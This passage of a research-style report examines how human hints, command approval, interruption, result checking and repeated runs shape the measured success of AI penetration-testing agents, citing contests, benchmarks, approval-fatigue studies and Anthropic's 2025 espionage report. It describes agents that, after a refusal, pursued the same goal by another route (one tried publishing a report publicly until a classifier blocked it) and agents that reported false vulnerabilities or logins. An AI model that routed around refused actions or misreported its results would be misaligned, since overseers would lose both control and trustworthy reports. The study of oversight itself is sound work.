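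In one of them, the agent had to find the password for a program that opens a window on the screen. The agent had only a command line and no screen, and it used up its budget trying to make the program start. A person experienced in such puzzles then stepped in three times:

- She told the agent to stop trying to run the program and read its code instead. (This redirected its attention.)
- She supplied a public list of common passwords that a firewall had stopped the agent from downloading. (This was practical help, closer to relaying than to hinting.)
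- Once the agent had checked how the program decrypted the flag, she prompted it to look more widely through the code. (This was little more than encouragement.)

Although the person never named the solution, the agent then discovered that it had to reproduce thousands of random-number calls to recover the flag, and it did all of that work itself.

The contestants were often less help to their assistant. Before the contest, most expected to work by trial and error or to refine the assistant's ideas with it. In practice, they most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution. When the assistant suggested a command, they typically returned the output within about 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions, so many were in effect only passing commands and output back and forth. On hard challenges, those with little security knowledge tended to follow the assistant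 even when its approach had no chance of working, and some just kept asking for the flag.

Stronger contestants gave the assistant extra information. One high-scoring team, for example, told it that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, which gave the model a lead. People experienced in using AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little experience. Hints may not explain the whole difference, since the experienced group also tended to know how to phrase a request and organise the work. The agent's second place doesn't prove that people made the models worse, because the agent had been built to solve challenges by itself and the contestants' assistant had not.

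Hints in a mixed team can also go from the model to the person. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes a newer player at another contest who was stuck on a type of problem they had never seen. The assistant identified the type of problem and suggested a suitable approach, but did not produce the flag. This is one player's experience, but it shows why "assisted" needs explaining, since here the model was giving hints to the person solving the challenge.

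### Has the gap narrowed?

The table compares the main results. The last column shows the net number of extra successes divided by the number of tasks the model failed without help.

| Study | Model | Alone | With help | Gap in points | Share of failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happe and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 33 | 50% |
| Happe and colleagues, with running summary | GPT-4-Turbo | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 17 | 50% |
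| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 5 of 40 | 7 of 40 | 5 | 6% |
| Gioacchini and colleagues | GPT-4o | 7 of 33 | 21 of 33 | 42 | 54% |
| Probst and colleagues | GPT-4o | 5 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 25 | 43% |
| Tang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 of 17 | 14 of 17 | 12 | 40% |

In percentage points, the gap for the newest model is much smaller than the one in AutoPenBench, partly because an agent that already solves 12 of 17 challenges can gain at most 29 points. PentestGPT v2 took over 12 of the 13 machines in its benchmark unaided, so hints could add at most one machine there.

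It is unclear whether human help recovers a smaller share of failures with newer models. People recovered 54% of GPT-4o's failures in AutoPenBench and 40% of the Sonnet 4.5 agent's in the contest, but one more success in the contest would have raised the second figure to 60%, and the tasks, scaffolds and helpers differed. The safest conclusion is that newer models fail less often, which leaves less for a helper to do.

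Stronger models than Sonnet 4.5 have since appeared, and current evaluations often don't include a helper. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), for example, uses Cybench challenges but gives the agent only a command line, Python and a way to submit the flag. This setup doesn't measure how much a helper would add to the agent's success.

### What else changes when someone helps

In most of these experiments, whoever wrote the hints knew where the weakness was. Each one-sentence hint pointed to the right part of the system, so the model could ignore the rest. Probst and colleagues defend this as light supervision, because testers could get similar information from scanning tools or earlier stages of an attack. This is partly convincing, but a scanning tool may list many suspicious settings, most of them harmless, whereas the hint writer had already picked out the one that mattered.

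Operators who don't know the answer can also mislead the model. The tool in *PenTest2.0* (2025) marks a human hint as high priority when passing it to the model, so the model may pursue a wrong hint instead of a better approach it generated itself.

The timing of help matters too. In the contest, the developers returned only to challenges the agent had already failed, so their help could raise the score but never lower it. Some of those failures might also have been bad luck. If the agent had a one-in-five chance of solving each of the five challenges on another attempt, it could expect to solve one without help. A fair comparison would also have given it another unassisted attempt. Bad luck is a poor explanation for the failure on the challenge with the password program, because the agent would still have had no screen and faced the same firewall.

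Chance also affects the comparison in AutoPenBench, which counts one machine as a failure for the unassisted agent and a success for the assisted one. In ten later runs on that machine, the unassisted agent exploited the weakness four times. The comparison therefore gives human help full credit for a machine that the agent could sometimes exploit alone.

Records of ordinary use can understate how much hints help. Operators tend to give hints when a run is going badly, so runs with hints may fail more often than runs without them, even if every hint was useful. Researchers therefore can't measure the assistance gap by comparing the two groups in old logs. They need to decide in advance which runs will get help.

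Cybench's prewritten sub-task questions provide the same help in every run, which makes the experiment easy to repeat, but they follow one route to the flag and don't respond to what the agent has just done. A live helper can see that the agent is misusing the right program and say so, although another helper might miss it. GPT-4o's success rate rose by 5 points with the fixed questions and by 42 with a person responding to its reports. The type of help may well explain some of that difference, but not all of it, because the tasks were also different.

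Human help often comes with other changes to how the agent works. The assisted agent in AutoPenBench cleared its working record after each sub-task and kept only a short report, which Gioacchini and colleagues say helped it focus. An unassisted agent could do the same at regular intervals, so part of the 42-point gain may come from better record-keeping.

### Whose success is it?

An assisted result can be read as a measure of what a realistic team can do. Outside an experiment, operators can step in when they see a model make a mistake, and tools such as the original PentestGPT let users correct the plan. On this view, an unassisted score understates the danger from an attacker who knows a little and pays attention. The contest partly supports this view, since three brief interventions turned a failed run into a success.

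Others would answer that an assisted success cannot be credited to the model. In the extreme case, a helper who supplied every command could get a perfect score from any model able to copy text. AutoPenBench's 64% success rate measures the combined performance of GPT-4o and one particular helper.

The second reading correctly describes what the number measures, though the first is right that teams matter. A team attacking an unfamiliar network has nobody who already knows the solution, so a score obtained with help from someone who does is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Contestants are a better model of a realistic team because they didn't know the answers either, and their help ranged from useful observations to repeated requests for the flag.

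Software may be able to replace some of this human help. In the experiment by Happe and colleagues, a running summary improved GPT-4-Turbo's score as much as a human hint did. Therefore, even if a large assistance gap reflects what people contribute today, the agent may no longer need them after its next update.

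## Approving and interrupting agents in authorised tests

When an agent runs its own commands, the tester is still responsible for what they do. AutoPentest required the tester to approve or reject each shell command before it ran. Other tools require approval less often or not at all, and rely on the tester to notice when something is going wrong.

### What the tester answers for

A client's permission covers only particular systems. An agent that follows a link or tries a stolen password elsewhere can end up on a machine belonging to the client's supplier, who has not agreed to the test. Most countries treat breaking into a computer without permission as a crime, so a command that is lawful against one address can be an offence against another. Alias Robotics' *Cybersecurity AI (CAI)*, which introduces the company's open-source framework, prohibits unlawful use and warns that unauthorised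 tampering with running systems can cause serious harm to people and property. Since the agent itself cannot be prosecuted, this in effect leaves the user to keep it within the law.

An authorised test can still cause damage. A tester can reset a practice machine, but a client's customers may be using the server she is attacking, and a command that would prove a weakness might also crash the service or change real records. Whether to run it depends on things a scan rarely reveals, such as whether the client has a recent backup or is halfway through the monthly payroll, but the tester can phone the client and ask.

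### Where to put the gate

Testers can supervise an agent in roughly four ways.

| Arrangement | What the tester sees | What she decides | Cost in time | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every command | One command before it runs | Whether it may run | High, and the agent waits each time | She approves from habit or can't tell what the command will do |
| Approval at each phase | Findings so far and a plan for the next phase | Whether to continue, and by which route | A few longer pauses | The agent departs from a plan that looked sound |
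| Approval only outside an agreed scope | Actions that a rule or a second model has flagged | Whether to make an exception | Low once someone has written the rules | The rules let through a harmful action inside the scope |
| Monitoring with a stop button | A running log | When to step in | No waiting, but hours of attention | She notices too late |

If an agent runs 400 commands in a day and the tester spends 15 seconds approving each one, the approvals take 100 minutes, spread over the whole day so that she can do little else. If she instead reviews the work once per phase, four ten-minute reviews take 40 minutes. Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away.

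A tester who approves commands one at a time also has a limited view of what they do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show a command but not its effects on the user's files. Approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script, for example, permits whatever code the script contains. Agents that attack systems often write their own scripts, so a penetration tester would have to read each one to know what she was allowing.

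A phase review gives the tester more information to base a decision on. It fits most naturally between finding a weakness and exploiting it, because the risk of damage usually rises sharply at that point. However, attacks loop back to earlier phases, so a tester who approved "exploitation" in the morning may not have meant to include a database server that the agent discovers in the afternoon.

The simplest rule for requiring approval outside an agreed scope is a list of permitted addresses, which the network can enforce. The list would stop an attack on a supplier's machine outside the scope, but not an attack on a permitted machine at a bad time, such as during payroll. Claude Code's auto mode applies a broader rule. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a separate classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive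 or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then tries a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool returns to manual approval. Anthropic built these rules for programmers. Penetration testers would need different ones, because much of their legitimate work looks like the actions the classifier is meant to block.

*Agent Intervention*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's model evaluation software, describes several ways to stop a running agent. The user can attach to the agent and read its transcript live. One key interrupts the agent so that the user can send it a message and let it continue. Other keys cancel a single tool call or end the whole attempt. Some agents' code has no way to receive a message, so the user can only watch and cancel. That can prevent further damage, but it doesn't let the user correct a mistake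 and have the agent carry on. Stopping an agent also can't recall a command that has already reached the target.

### Pausing and redirecting CAI

CAI relies mainly on monitoring. The tester types a task at its prompt and the agent starts work. *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025) divides that work into interactions and turns. In an interaction, the model reasons once and then calls zero or more tools. A turn consists of one or more interactions and ends when the agent judges that it has nothing more to do, so unless the tester interrupts, the agent decides when the tester can next give input.

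The tester can step in sooner by pressing Ctrl+C at any point during execution. For example, if the agent is guessing passwords on a shop's live website and she sees that it has begun to lock customers out of their accounts, she can interrupt it, tell it to leave the login page alone and look at the search page instead, and then let it continue. Her correction only adds text to the record that the model reads. The agent can still reach the login page, and could go back there if it later loses or misinterprets the instruction.

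CAI also has limits that work without a tester, including settings for a maximum number of turns and a maximum spend in dollars. Alias Robotics' *Architecture* describes "guardrails" that check the agent's commands before they run and block dangerous ones, such as those that would copy data out. They also screen incoming text for attempts to hijack the agent, since a page on the target could contain instructions meant for it. The user can switch the guardrails off.

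Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, who developed CAI, call the framework semi-autonomous and consider fully autonomous systems "premature" because such systems struggle with complex tasks. They say security work still needs human "teleoperation", a robotics term for controlling a machine from a distance, to supply expertise and judgement. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) argues that a person has to decide how to disclose a serious weakness, and that judging how much a weakness matters often takes context the model lacks. He also worries that companies that buy an "autonomous" tool will reduce oversight just when they need it most.

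This is compatible with the same group's 2026 paper, which describes human oversight as optional. CAI will run whether or not anyone presses Ctrl+C, but a company may still be unwise to leave it unsupervised. In the later paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues add that supervision is a difficult skill. They compare it to aviation and medicine, where people must stay competent to take over systems they rarely control directly.

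*CAI* (2025), the paper that introduced the CAI framework, presents it as a way for people outside the security profession to hunt for bugs. These users can press Ctrl+C to interrupt the agent as easily as an expert can, but they may not recognise when to do so.

### Scope in the instructions: CSI

Alias Robotics also makes CSI, a tool that runs on Claude Code by default and can switch to CAI or OpenAI's Codex. Its *CSI Quick Start Guide* has testers control the agent mainly through how they word each request. It recommends giving the agent one objective at a time, such as scanning a machine and listing the findings without exploiting them. The tester then picks out the relevant findings and bases the next request on them. Because the agent stops when it has done what was asked, this has much the same effect as approval at each phase, even though the software has no approval step.

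The guide also tells users to name the target and its boundaries, because vague scope leads to "incomplete or out-of-bounds actions". In its example, the user confines the test to a staging site (a copy of a website for trying out changes) and excludes the administration page.

A boundary in the instructions works only if the agent obeys it. The guide's sample command for starting a session with web-testing tools includes a "yolo" option, which the guide doesn't explain. Among users of coding agents, "YOLO mode" means that the agent may do everything without asking for approval. If the option means the same in CSI, only a sentence in the request keeps the agent away from the administration page, unless the tester has set up another barrier.

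### How programmers approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which mainly covers people writing software, found that experienced users used automatic approval more often than newcomers but also interrupted the agent more often. It counted automatic approval by session and interruptions by turn, so the two rates can't be compared directly.

In a session of 20 turns, an experienced user would interrupt about twice, at a rate of around 9% of turns, and a newcomer about once, at 5%. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to interrupt, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026.

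Anthropic staff intervened an average of 3.3 times per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate suggests that staff were not simply neglecting the agent, although more capable models or better instructions could explain the drop in interventions as easily as greater trust.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other organisations had built on its models. Claude classified 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as involving a person, compared with 67% on the most complex tasks, which included searching for unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. Many of the riskiest actions appeared to come from security evaluations, not real operations.

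This is only indirect evidence about penetration tests. Anthropic observes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because a programmer can test and compare the results before releasing them. A tester can't undo an exploit after trying it on a client's live server. The growth in automatic approval also partly reflects the product's settings, since new users at the time started with manual approval and had to choose to switch. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

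### Approval fatigue

Anthropic made that change partly because manual approval was catching so little. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That proves little by itself, since most requests are probably harmless. The company therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing which behaviour was under study. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. (The command never ran.)

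Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Testers caught only six that it would have allowed, so adding a human approver to the classifier would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

The experiment has limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code and was explaining a change to it. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had less to lose than a penetration tester on a client's network. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points to the 11% of commands that the classifier missed. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode defeats attempts to hijack the agent.

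In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a weaker version of the same pattern in code review, a slower kind of approval. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest, comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. But the researchers did not measure code quality directly, and if the agents had improved, approving more of their work would have been reasonable.

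Fatigue also leads people to stop requiring approval. As of June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had allowed actions automatically in 80 of these, and the prompt gave too little information in 31, with some reports counted in both groups. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

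None of these studies observed penetration testers. Testers are trained and bound by a contract, which should help, but I would not expect them to be immune. A command that deletes a database stands out in a programming session, but nearly every command in a penetration test is hostile to some computer, and the dangerous one may differ from the rest by a single digit in an address.

Fewer, larger decisions seem to get more attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they show that people are reading the plans. Even the experienced reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* approved fewer than half of the submissions they looked at. This favours requiring approval for each phase rather than every command, with automatic checks for the smaller steps.

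### Does an approval show control?

An approval shows that a tester had an opportunity to stop the agent, but not whether she would have used it. A tester who reads each of 200 commands and would refuse a bad one may leave the same log as a tester who presses "yes" to them all while answering email. Telling them apart would require a planted command like the one in Anthropic's experiment.

Suppose the first tester approves 199 commands and refuses one because it is aimed at the wrong computer. She has refused only 0.5% of the requests, but without her the agent might have attacked a company that never gave permission. Henke's few refusals with AutoPentest included commands of this kind. Approvals can also differ in importance, since permission to copy a database matters more than many permissions to list files. The few approvals in the 2025 espionage campaign therefore deserve separate attention.

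Refusing an agent's request prevents an action only if the agent has no other way to do the same thing. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then continued with another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the intended boundary. Similarly, at Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A penetration tester who refuses one login to a server may need to forbid all access to that server, because the agent could find another way in.

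Approvers also choose only among the actions the agent proposes. A tester who interrupts CAI to send it to a different part of the site changes the plan, and she must have followed the run closely enough to see that it needed changing. An interruption is therefore better evidence of control than an approval.

Mayoral-Vilches argues that anyone who can veto an action is a working part of the system's decision-making. This is a fair reason not to call such a system fully autonomous, but it is little evidence of how well people use the veto. In Anthropic's experiment, the people with a veto let the dangerous command through 86% of the time.

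## Checking claimed results and restarting failed runs

A tester who approves a command still doesn't know whether the agent will report the result correctly. Agents report weaknesses that don't exist and passwords that don't work, as Claude sometimes did in the 2025 espionage campaign, so someone has to check which claims are true. Someone also has to decide what to do when a run fails. Accounts of successful attacks often leave out both jobs, because the checking happens after the agent has finished and the failed runs produced nothing to describe.

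### Agents and professionals on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested people and agents on a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in everyday use. The Stanford-led team paid ten professional testers $2,000 each to look for weaknesses for up to ten hours of active work. It also ran several existing agents and its own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor model assigns tasks to other copies of a model. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

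ARTEMIS ran in two configurations. One used GPT-5 throughout, and the other combined several supervisor models with Claude Sonnet 4 for the individual tasks. The table also includes CyAgent, a simpler scaffold.

| Who reported | Reports | Valid | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Ten professionals combined | 71 | 69 | 97% |

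A report could be invalid because it was false or repeated an earlier one. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid reports.

The multi-model version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine professionals. Testers earned points for the difficulty and severity of each valid finding and lost none for false ones, so the ranking doesn't reflect how much checking their reports required. This version made two false reports and rated both "high" or "critical", so a client's staff who began with the reports rated most serious would have spent some time on weaknesses that didn't exist.

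Some false reports came from misread replies. ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in with default passwords because the server had returned the standard code for a successful request. But the logins had failed, and the server had sent the agent back to the login page. A person using a browser would have recognized the failure immediately.

### Who checked ARTEMIS's findings

ARTEMIS has a triage module that checks each finding before submitting it. The module first checks whether the finding is a plausible weakness, falls within the agreed scope and is new. It then tries to reproduce the weakness. If that works, it assigns a severity and writes the report. If a finding fails at either step, the module returns it to the supervisor with an explanation.

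Lin and colleagues say the triage module greatly reduces the risk of false reports, but they did not run ARTEMIS without it to measure its effect. CyAgent had no such module, yet a larger share of its reports were valid than of ARTEMIS's reports with the same model. That comparison is weak because CyAgent submitted only five reports, mostly on simple problems that a scanner can find. Still, almost half of the reports from ARTEMIS with GPT-5 were invalid after automatic triage. Reproducing a finding is a poor test if the agent misreads the result the same way each time.

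The researchers and the university's IT staff together made the final assessment of the reports and fixed the weaknesses. While the agents ran, a researcher watched them constantly and could end the session, and someone from the IT department monitored the network. Nobody observed any unsafe or out-of-scope activity.

The IT staff also knew about the test, and manually allowed suspicious actions that the university's defences would normally have blocked. They weren't operating the agents, but their decisions affected what both the agents and the professionals could do next.

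The study's cost comparison leaves out all of this work. It puts the GPT-5 version at about $18 an hour, which covers only payments for model use, and a professional at $60. A client also has to review a professional's report, but doesn't need someone to watch the professional all day, ready to stop the test.

Checking reports also can't reveal what the agent overlooked. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could take control of a Windows machine through a remote-access device. ARTEMIS reported lesser faults in the same kind of device and moved on. When Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version hints about this weakness and three others it had missed, it found each at least once. Someone who only checked its original reports would have had no reason to give those hints. ARTEMIS, in turn, broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers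 wouldn't load its login page.

### Human review before a bug bounty

HackerOne runs bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report weaknesses in their systems, and ranks the people who submit reports. In 2025 an AI system from XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking. According to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, the system had reported 285 vulnerabilities.

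XBOW says the system is fully autonomous and "requires no human input". But the company's founder, Oege de Moor, told the news site CyberScoop that people guided and prompted the system at the start and validated its findings at the end. HackerOne requires this validation for AI-generated reports. People also went through the programmes' scopes and policies by hand.

These accounts are compatible if "no human input" refers only to the time between setting up the system and reviewing its findings. Reviewing reports after a run changes the published results, although it isn't an intervention. Systems that produced 300 and 3,000 reports could both end up with 285 after review, and that total wouldn't show how many reports the reviewers had rejected.

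XBOW also automates part of the checking. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an NYU professor who works at XBOW, credits its success to deterministic validation, which uses ordinary programs with fixed rules, instead of a language model, to check whether a finding is real. On a practice machine, a program can compare the agent's answer with the hidden flag. A similar check could have caught ARTEMIS's false logins by requesting a page that only a logged-in user can open. Fixed rules are less useful for judging whether a real weakness matters to a particular business.

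If nobody checks an agent's reports before submission, the company that receives them has to, so an agent that seems to need no human review may be leaving that work to the company's staff. HackerOne's *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* warns that vulnerabilities invented by language models can be difficult to distinguish from real ones.

### Three ways to try again

An operator whose agent has failed can make a *fresh start* by clearing the agent's record, resetting the target and giving the same instructions again. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the agent may try a different approach and succeed.

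She can also have the agent *resume from saved notes*. The agent then keeps a summary of what it learned but loses the full record, including any clutter. ARTEMIS does this automatically. If its supervisor model ends a session before the allotted time is up, the software summarises the work, clears the record and starts another session. The multi-model version can also switch to a different supervisor model when it restarts. OpenAI's Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes in the university test, and someone would have had to tell it to continue.

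Finally, the operator can run the agent several times and pick the best result. This is easy on a practice machine, where a run either produces the flag or doesn't, but on a real network she first has to find out which runs succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds in two of ten runs and falsely claims success in another four. She has six claims to check, and if she picks the most impressive one without checking, it may well be false. Repeating runs can therefore increase the need for validation.

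### PentestGPT on HackTheBox

The 2023 study of PentestGPT shows how much a result can depend on whether one counts runs or machines. Besides their main benchmark, Deng and colleagues tried the tool five times on each of ten HackTheBox machines that were then open to players worldwide. An attempt succeeded if it captured the flag that proves full control of the machine.

| Machine | Difficulty | Successful runs out of 5 |
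|---|---|---|
| Sau | Easy | 5 |
| PC | Easy | 4 |
| Pilgrimage | Easy | 3 |
| MonitorsTwo | Easy | 3 |
| Topology | Easy | 0 |
| Agile | Medium | 2 |
| Authority, Jupiter, OnlyForYou, Sandworm | Medium | 0 each |

PentestGPT succeeded in 17 of 50 runs (34%), but it took over five of the ten machines (50%) at least once. Deng and colleagues count a machine as solved after a single success, arguing that real testers and contestants can also try repeatedly.

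The paper gives three different totals for the machines solved. The introduction has four, the discussion of the results has five (four easy and one medium), and the bottom row of the table has six. The table's individual rows support five. The reported average cost of $21.90 per target seems to use the wrong total, because it equals the full cost of $131.50 divided by six. Dividing by five gives $26.30.

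Deng and colleagues applied the same rule to 21 challenges from picoMini, a capture-the-flag contest. PentestGPT solved nine of them at least once, earning 1,400 points and 24th place among 248 teams. But only 26 of its 105 runs succeeded, and it solved two of the nine challenges only once in five attempts. At these success rates, one run per challenge would earn about 720 points on average. The 1,400-point score is reasonable for comparison with teams that could also retry, but a user who runs the tool once shouldn't expect it.

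### The chance of at least one success

If each run succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When runs are independent, the probability that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds in 20% of its runs has a 67% chance of at least one success in five runs and an 89% chance in ten. The chance rises because the operator has given the agent more attempts, even though the agent is no better at the task.

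PentestGPT's results show why this formula can mislead. At PentestGPT's overall success rate of 34%, the formula gives an 87% chance of solving any given machine at least once in five runs. PentestGPT should have solved nearly nine of the ten machines, but it solved five. The runs weren't independent, because all five attempts at a machine share that machine's difficulty. PentestGPT solved Sau in every run and Topology in none. If a model lacks the technique that a machine requires, a sixth run will probably fail for the same reason as the first five.

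Runs can also affect one another directly. If nobody resets the target, an early attempt may lock an account that a later attempt needs, or leave behind a file that makes the later attempt easier. In an intrusion campaign, a failed attempt can alert the defenders, who may close the weakness before the next attempt. The operator also brings knowledge of earlier failures to later runs, even if the agent keeps no record of them.

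### Attempts on the UK institute's ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports both whether any attempt succeeded and how many did. Its cyber ranges are simulated company networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates a site with industrial equipment. Zero Energy, which AISI introduced later in 2026, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

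| Reported | Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

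The first row comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which called Mythos Preview the first model to solve The Last Ones from start to finish. It also reported that the model completed an average of 22 of 32 steps across all ten attempts. This shows that many of the failed runs got a long way, which isn't clear from "solved" or "3 of 10" alone.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate. Three successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. The rise from three successes to six in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* could therefore be luck, although the newer version's success on Cooling Tower also suggests an improvement. According to The Decoder, AISI first reported two completions in ten for GPT-5.5. In May, AISI reported three in ten and didn't explain the change in that post.

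The number of attempts also affects which model is the first to solve a range. A model with a 10% chance per run has a 41% chance of at least one success in five runs and a 65% chance in ten. For its April report, AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each, but gave some older models only five at that length. Those models also made much less progress on average, so the extra attempts probably didn't decide the result, though they could when models perform similarly.

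AISI keeps its longest runs going without human intervention. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), when the agent's record of a run on The Last Ones gets too long, the software condenses it and the agent continues from the shorter version. A fixed token budget limits the run, so nobody has to decide when to stop it. AISI expects models would do better still with more than 100 million tokens, so some runs may have failed because their budget was too small.

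AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded on Zero Energy "in every completed run", without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that "completed" excludes a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run, which an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short. It is fair to exclude such a run, but readers still need to know about it, because "every completed run" would also be true if someone had stopped all the runs that were going badly.

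Repeating a test doesn't correct an error that affects every run. A configuration error gave both Astra models more access to Zero Energy's internal systems than AISI had intended. All 23 successes started with that extra access, so they provide little evidence of whether the models could have gained it on their own.

Repeated attempts are becoming cheap, though they can still take a long time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so a dozen attempts would cost about $2,000. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours, so an attacker running one attempt at a time would wait nearly two days for each result. AISI said that a person steering the agent might improve the results, but it didn't test this.

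The chance of at least one success is the more alarming figure because an attacker may need to succeed only once. But The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. If an attacker needs ten attempts at a real company, defenders could detect any of the nine failed attempts before the one that succeeds.

### When a restart counts as help

Repeating a run does not bias the result if nobody uses what happened in one attempt to improve the next or to choose which attempts to count.

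| Decision | Neutral repetition | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| When to stop | A limit set in advance runs out | The operator judges that the agent is stuck |
| How to start again | Same instructions, with the target reset | The operator changes the instructions or notes because of the failure |
| What to report | All runs, with exclusions under a rule set in advance | The operator leaves out runs after seeing how they went |

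Deciding that a run is stuck takes skill. An experienced tester may recognise a dead end after ten minutes and end the run, saving hours of work and leaving more time and money for the next one. Ending a run is an intervention even if the tester never sends the agent a message.

An operator's decision to abandon runs can distort the reported success rate. Suppose she starts ten runs, abandons five that look hopeless, and three of the other five succeed. If she counts only the completed runs, the agent's success rate is 60%, but across all ten it is 30%. Some of the abandoned runs might have recovered, so even the 30% reflects her judgement as well as the agent's ability.

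Fixed limits reduce this problem but can still require judgement. In Henke's comparison, a run restarted after 20 minutes without progress, so someone had to decide what counted as progress. A limit on time or tokens is easier to apply consistently, though it will sometimes end a run just before it would have succeeded.

An operator who carries a lesson from one run into the next gives the agent a hint, as the tester in the invented test did when she added two lines to the instructions. Such a change is an intervention in the series of attempts, though not in the new run itself.

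The agent deserves more of the credit when software, rather than an operator, carries what was learned from one session to the next. ARTEMIS writes its own summary between sessions, and nobody corrects the mistakes in it. An operator who deleted a false conclusion from that summary would be helping the agent in the same way as a user of the 2023 PentestGPT who corrected its task tree. Even a one-line change would keep the agent from spending the next session acting on its mistake.

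## Approvals in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, and that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work. The group's operators picked the targets, and at several points Claude needed their approval to continue. They seem to have spent very little time on these decisions, but Anthropic has published few details about how they made them.

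### The operation and its scale

A Chinese state-sponsored group attacked technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, according to Anthropic's full report on the case, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions among about 30 targets. Some press coverage confused the targets with the successful intrusions. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, opens by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations.

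Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned the accounts it found and notified victims. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, later told Congress that Anthropic had noticed the operation within two weeks of the first confirmed attack (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

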